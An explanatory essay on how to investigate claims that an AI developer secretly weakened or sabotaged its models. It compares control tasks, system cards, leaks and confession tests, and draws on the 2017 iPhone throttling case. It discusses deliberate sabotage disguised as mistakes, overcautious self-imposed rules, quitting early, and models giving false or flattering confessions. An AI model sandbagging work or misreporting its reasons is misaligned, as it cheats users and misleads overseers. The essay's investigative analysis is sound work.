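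| Overcaution | A rule in the log or notes before the unwanted change, mostly in long tasks | Delete the rule and run the task again |
| Trained values | The same objection in short, fresh conversations | Replace skin tone with a neutral preference, such as height |
| Quitting early | Few or no experiments in the log | Count the experiments that Claude started |
| Ordinary mistakes | Similar faults in other subjects and with other models | Give several models copies of the same project |

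The loss could also come from a cut made to save money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the new models write up to 30% faster than version 5.1 and cost less, so it's worth comparing how many reasoning tokens the new models and version 5.1 use on identical tasks.

A developer could try to make sabotage look like ordinary mistakes. Each log would then contain only a plausible error, and reading more logs wouldn't help. But the sabotage would achieve nothing unless it caused more errors in the target subject than elsewhere, so a comparison with matched control tasks could still expose it. Equal error rates on the target and control tasks are therefore stronger evidence of innocence than a log with no incriminating text.

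For research projects that take days, random assignment is the best way to make such a comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

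METR's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude models ruin machine-learning research at every stage. But it doesn't rule out a handicap in Fable 5.2, because METR tested an earlier version. Both groups also used Claude, so the pilot wouldn't reveal a handicap shared by both models. A more direct test of the accusation would add a group using a rival company's model and control tasks from other subjects.

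### Why a model's confession proves little

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that Schirano also said Claude would admit "it was a mistake" but wouldn't explain. Even taken at face value, this is an admission of error, not sabotage.

Breunig argues that asking a model about its motives doesn't prove anything, because models are trained to be agreeable and almost always apologise to an angry user. Breunig suggests pretending to be angry after a model has done excellent work, and predicts that it will apologise for that too. A more basic problem is that a model has no memory of its training that it can look up, and in a long task the harness may have deleted the reasoning behind an earlier choice. If asked why it made that choice, the model writes a plausible explanation from whatever text remains.

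Breunig supports the argument with passages from the system card for Mythos 5.2. The model endorsed its constitution, the document that describes the values Anthropic wants it to have, but every response added that nobody should trust the endorsement because Anthropic had trained the model on that document. This isn't very strong support, because if the model's statements about itself are unreliable, that warning is unreliable too. The card contains better evidence from interviews about the model's welfare, in which some answers repeated, almost word for word, text already on the internet.

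Breunig gives no count of false confessions, but anyone can collect one. The investigator takes 20 pieces of sound work and 20 into which a person has inserted deliberate damage, shows each to the model as its own work, and makes the same accusation every time. Suppose it confesses to 19 of the damaged pieces and 17 of the sound ones. A confession is then only

(19/20) / (17/20) ≈ 1.1

times as likely when there was damage as when there wasn't. It would hardly change a sensible person's opinion. If the model confessed to 19 damaged pieces and one sound one, Breunig's claim would be wrong for that model and that kind of damage. The test would still measure only whether the model can recognise damage, and not whether it knows what its developer intended.

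A model's explanation of its own behavior isn't proof, but it can point to something the investigator can check. Breunig mentions the programmer Jesse Vincent, who routinely asks models why they did something odd and often learns about a forgotten instruction from hundreds of lines earlier. If Claude cites a rule in its notes, and the notes contain that rule with a timestamp from before the unwanted change, the notes are good evidence, and the confession only helped to find them. Denials need the same checking, since they may be just as mistaken.

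### Ranking the evidence

A statement about intent is more believable when it comes from people who would know, goes against their interests, and contains details that others can check. This gives the following rough order, from most to least useful for judging intent.

| Evidence | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System card with its change log | Finding deliberate limits that the developer admits | The developer chooses what to include and makes errors |
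| Measurements that others can repeat | Showing that a loss exists, where and since when | They rarely reveal a motive |
| Postmortem | Learning the mechanism and dates of a fault | The developer may miss a cause or leave one out |
| Release notes | Dating an announced change | They seldom give reasons, and many changes don't appear |
| Staff statement | Getting a quick answer to a specific accusation | The wording may be narrow, and data are often missing |
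| Leak | Seeing instructions that the developer meant to keep private | It may be fake, incomplete or out of date |
| The model's confession | Finding something to look up in the logs | An innocent model may confess too |

The order isn't fixed. A leak that several people can authenticate may be better evidence than any official document, and a measurement based on six tasks is weaker evidence than a careful statement from an engineer. A developer's admission deserves more weight than its denial. Anthropic had little to gain by falsely claiming that it hid limits in Fable 5, whereas a company that had secretly weakened a model would have an obvious reason to deny it.

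System cards are more informative than launch announcements, which are partly advertisements. The LessWrong essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that in June, only the card mentioned the hidden limits. Cards can also record losses that the developer didn't want. In the same card, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt in its own app while it worked on a fix in training. A customer who saw different answers in the app and the API could have found an explanation in the card.

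The cards contain mistakes, however, so their change logs are worth reading. In April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation from the card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, because the words had come from Opus 4.6. On 11 June, Anthropic corrected the name "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the Fable 5 card. Anyone comparing the two models from those figures might have given one model's score to the other. The company also corrected the effort level listed as Fable's best in a simulated business from "max" to "high".

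The same log records that Anthropic had replaced its description of the hidden limits, but in November screenshots of the original passage spread as if they described the current model. Faisal called one excerpt unverified. Its content matches the June card, and Arbus said that screenshots of an outdated card were circulating. The excerpt was apparently genuine, but it described an outdated version. Before using a screenshot, an investigator should find the full document, its date and any later corrections.

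### Combining evidence with odds

Several pieces of evidence may each be too weak to settle the matter but strong enough together. One way to combine them is to start with prior odds, which express how likely withholding seemed before the investigation, and multiply:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the developer is withholding the skill) / (chance of the evidence if it isn't).

The fraction is called a likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours withholding, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

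Suppose an investigator thinks withholding is uncommon and starts at 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. Tests then show that the loss follows a policy boundary: the model is worse at everything the developer's policy restricts and normal at similar tasks just outside. The investigator expects such a pattern in 80% of withholding cases and 10% of other cases, so the ratio is 8. The restricted model also does worse than its unrestricted twin. The investigator expects that in 50% of withholding cases and 10% of others, which gives a ratio of 5. The odds become

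(1/20) × 8 × 5 = 2,

or 2 to 1 in favour of withholding, a probability of about 67%. Then the developer denies it. If 90% of innocent developers would issue that denial and 45% of guilty ones would, the ratio is one half, and the odds fall to 1 to 1.

These numbers are invented, and in a real case they would be judgements, so it's worth repeating the calculation with lower and higher ratios. Ratios of 4 and 3 instead of 8 and 5 give a final probability of 23%, and ratios of 12 and 8 give 71%. An investigator who can't choose between these ratios doesn't know whether withholding is likely, and reporting only 50% would hide that.

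The calculation also goes wrong if two pieces of evidence have a common cause. For example, a routing fault might send requests about the restricted subject to an older model, but only on the restricted version's endpoint. This fault would produce both the loss along the policy boundary and the gap with the twin. The investigator must then estimate how likely the gap is among innocent cases that already show the boundary pattern. If that probability is 50%, the same as in withholding cases, the second ratio falls from 5 to 1. The odds are then 8 to 20 before the denial and 4 to 20 after it, so the final probability is about 17% instead of 50%.

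This error is especially easy to make with online complaints. Someone who counts ten posts as separate evidence, each with a modest likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises odds of 1 to 20 to nearly 3 to 1. If all ten people were repeating one screenshot, the correct multiplier is 1.5, and the odds rise only to about 1 to 13.

Most of the losses for which developers have published a cause were accidents or general cuts, which suggests low prior odds of withholding, but this sample is biased because it leaves out any limit that stayed secret. A developer's record also matters. Anthropic hid limits on AI research in June 2026, so it makes sense to start with higher odds when someone accuses it of doing so again. The investigator should not then count the June episode again as new evidence.

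For the November claims about AI research, one might start with odds of 1 to 10 for secret withholding, double the earlier figure. Claude's confession might multiply those odds by 1.1, Astropulse's single comparison by 1.5, and Anthropic's specific denial by one half. The resulting odds are about 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%. Other people will choose different numbers, but secret withholding would become the most likely explanation only with a much larger ratio than screenshots can support. A repeatable loss on tasks that Anthropic says it left alone, such as traditional machine-learning research, would change the estimate considerably.

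### The slowed iPhones of 2017

A similar dispute over older iPhones has since been resolved. Many owners had long suspected that Apple slowed the phones down to sell new ones. In December 2017, a Reddit user reported that an iPhone 6s had become much faster after a battery replacement. Its score on one part of Geekbench, a program that measures a device's speed, rose from 1466 to 2526.

In *iPhone Performance and Battery Age* (2017), John Poole, the founder of the company that makes Geekbench, plotted scores from many iPhones by model and iOS version. With iOS 10.2, most iPhone 6s scores clustered around one speed. With iOS 10.2.1, separate clusters appeared at lower speeds, and they were more pronounced with iOS 11.2. The iPhone 7 showed the change only with iOS 11.2. Batteries age gradually, so wear alone couldn't explain why the pattern changed with a software update. Poole concluded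 that Apple had probably limited the speed of phones with worn batteries.

Two days after Poole's post, Apple confirmed that its software slowed the processor in phones with old batteries. It said it did this to prevent shutdowns, because an old battery sometimes can't supply enough power for a sudden burst of work. On 28 December, the company apologised for how it had communicated, cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29, and denied ever degrading its products to make customers buy new ones.

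The charts were strong evidence that the slowdown was deliberate. They showed a sharp start date, separate groups where there had been one, and a difference between phone models that matched the software history. Replacing the battery was like comparing the phone with an identical, unrestricted one, because the rest of the phone and its software stayed the same.

The charts didn't show why Apple had slowed the phones. A loss can be intended without serving the purpose that critics suspect. The battery test gives Apple's explanation some support, since a scheme to sell new phones would work better if a new battery didn't restore the speed. But Apple also benefited from owners not knowing that a new battery would help. In February 2017, it had truthfully told the press that its update reduced shutdowns, but it hadn't mentioned that the update slowed phones.

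Someone investigating an AI model has a harder job than Poole did. He could use Geekbench scores that people had recorded on many phones at different times, and an owner could keep a phone on its old software. Customers of a closed model can't refuse a change the developer makes on its servers, and they rarely have an archive of comparable results.

### Who can see inside

Answering some questions about intent requires internal evidence, such as the instructions given to engineers, the training data for a restricted skill, or test results from before and after a limit was added. Independent evaluators see some of this evidence by agreement with the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic employee. It also had ten business days of API access that showed the model's reasoning, which customers don't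 normally see in full.

METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement to assess its ability to do AI research. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, partly because of its strong performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly. The released model could still have had limited AI research skills, because Anthropic said it had limited only certain skills, and METR recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. METR elsewhere calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early", so the model that customers received may differ. Giving the tested and released versions the same kernel and language-model tasks would be an unusually direct test of what changed between them.

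METR's agreement wasn't meant to settle customers' complaints, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR used much more internal information for a separate report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, published on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was running at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers speed up. An evaluator may therefore know more than it can publish, and readers have to trust its judgement on the rest.

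Unlike evaluators, the European Commission doesn't need a developer's permission to investigate a model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer, appoint independent experts, and request access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

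The Act allows the Commission to use these powers to evaluate a model when the developer's documents aren't enough to check compliance, or to investigate serious risks from the most capable models. The Commission can't use them just because a model seems to underperform. When it asks for access, it must give its legal basis and reasons. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model's release, which could limit what the Commission can demand about abandoned experiments.

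The Act doesn't require a new model to be as good as the old one, but developers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what those models can and can't do. Secretly limiting a skill that one of these companies relies on could arguably breach this duty, which would give the Commission a reason to ask for internal records. But the Commission would have to protect the developer's trade secrets, so customers might learn that the developer had broken a rule without seeing the evidence of what it had intended.
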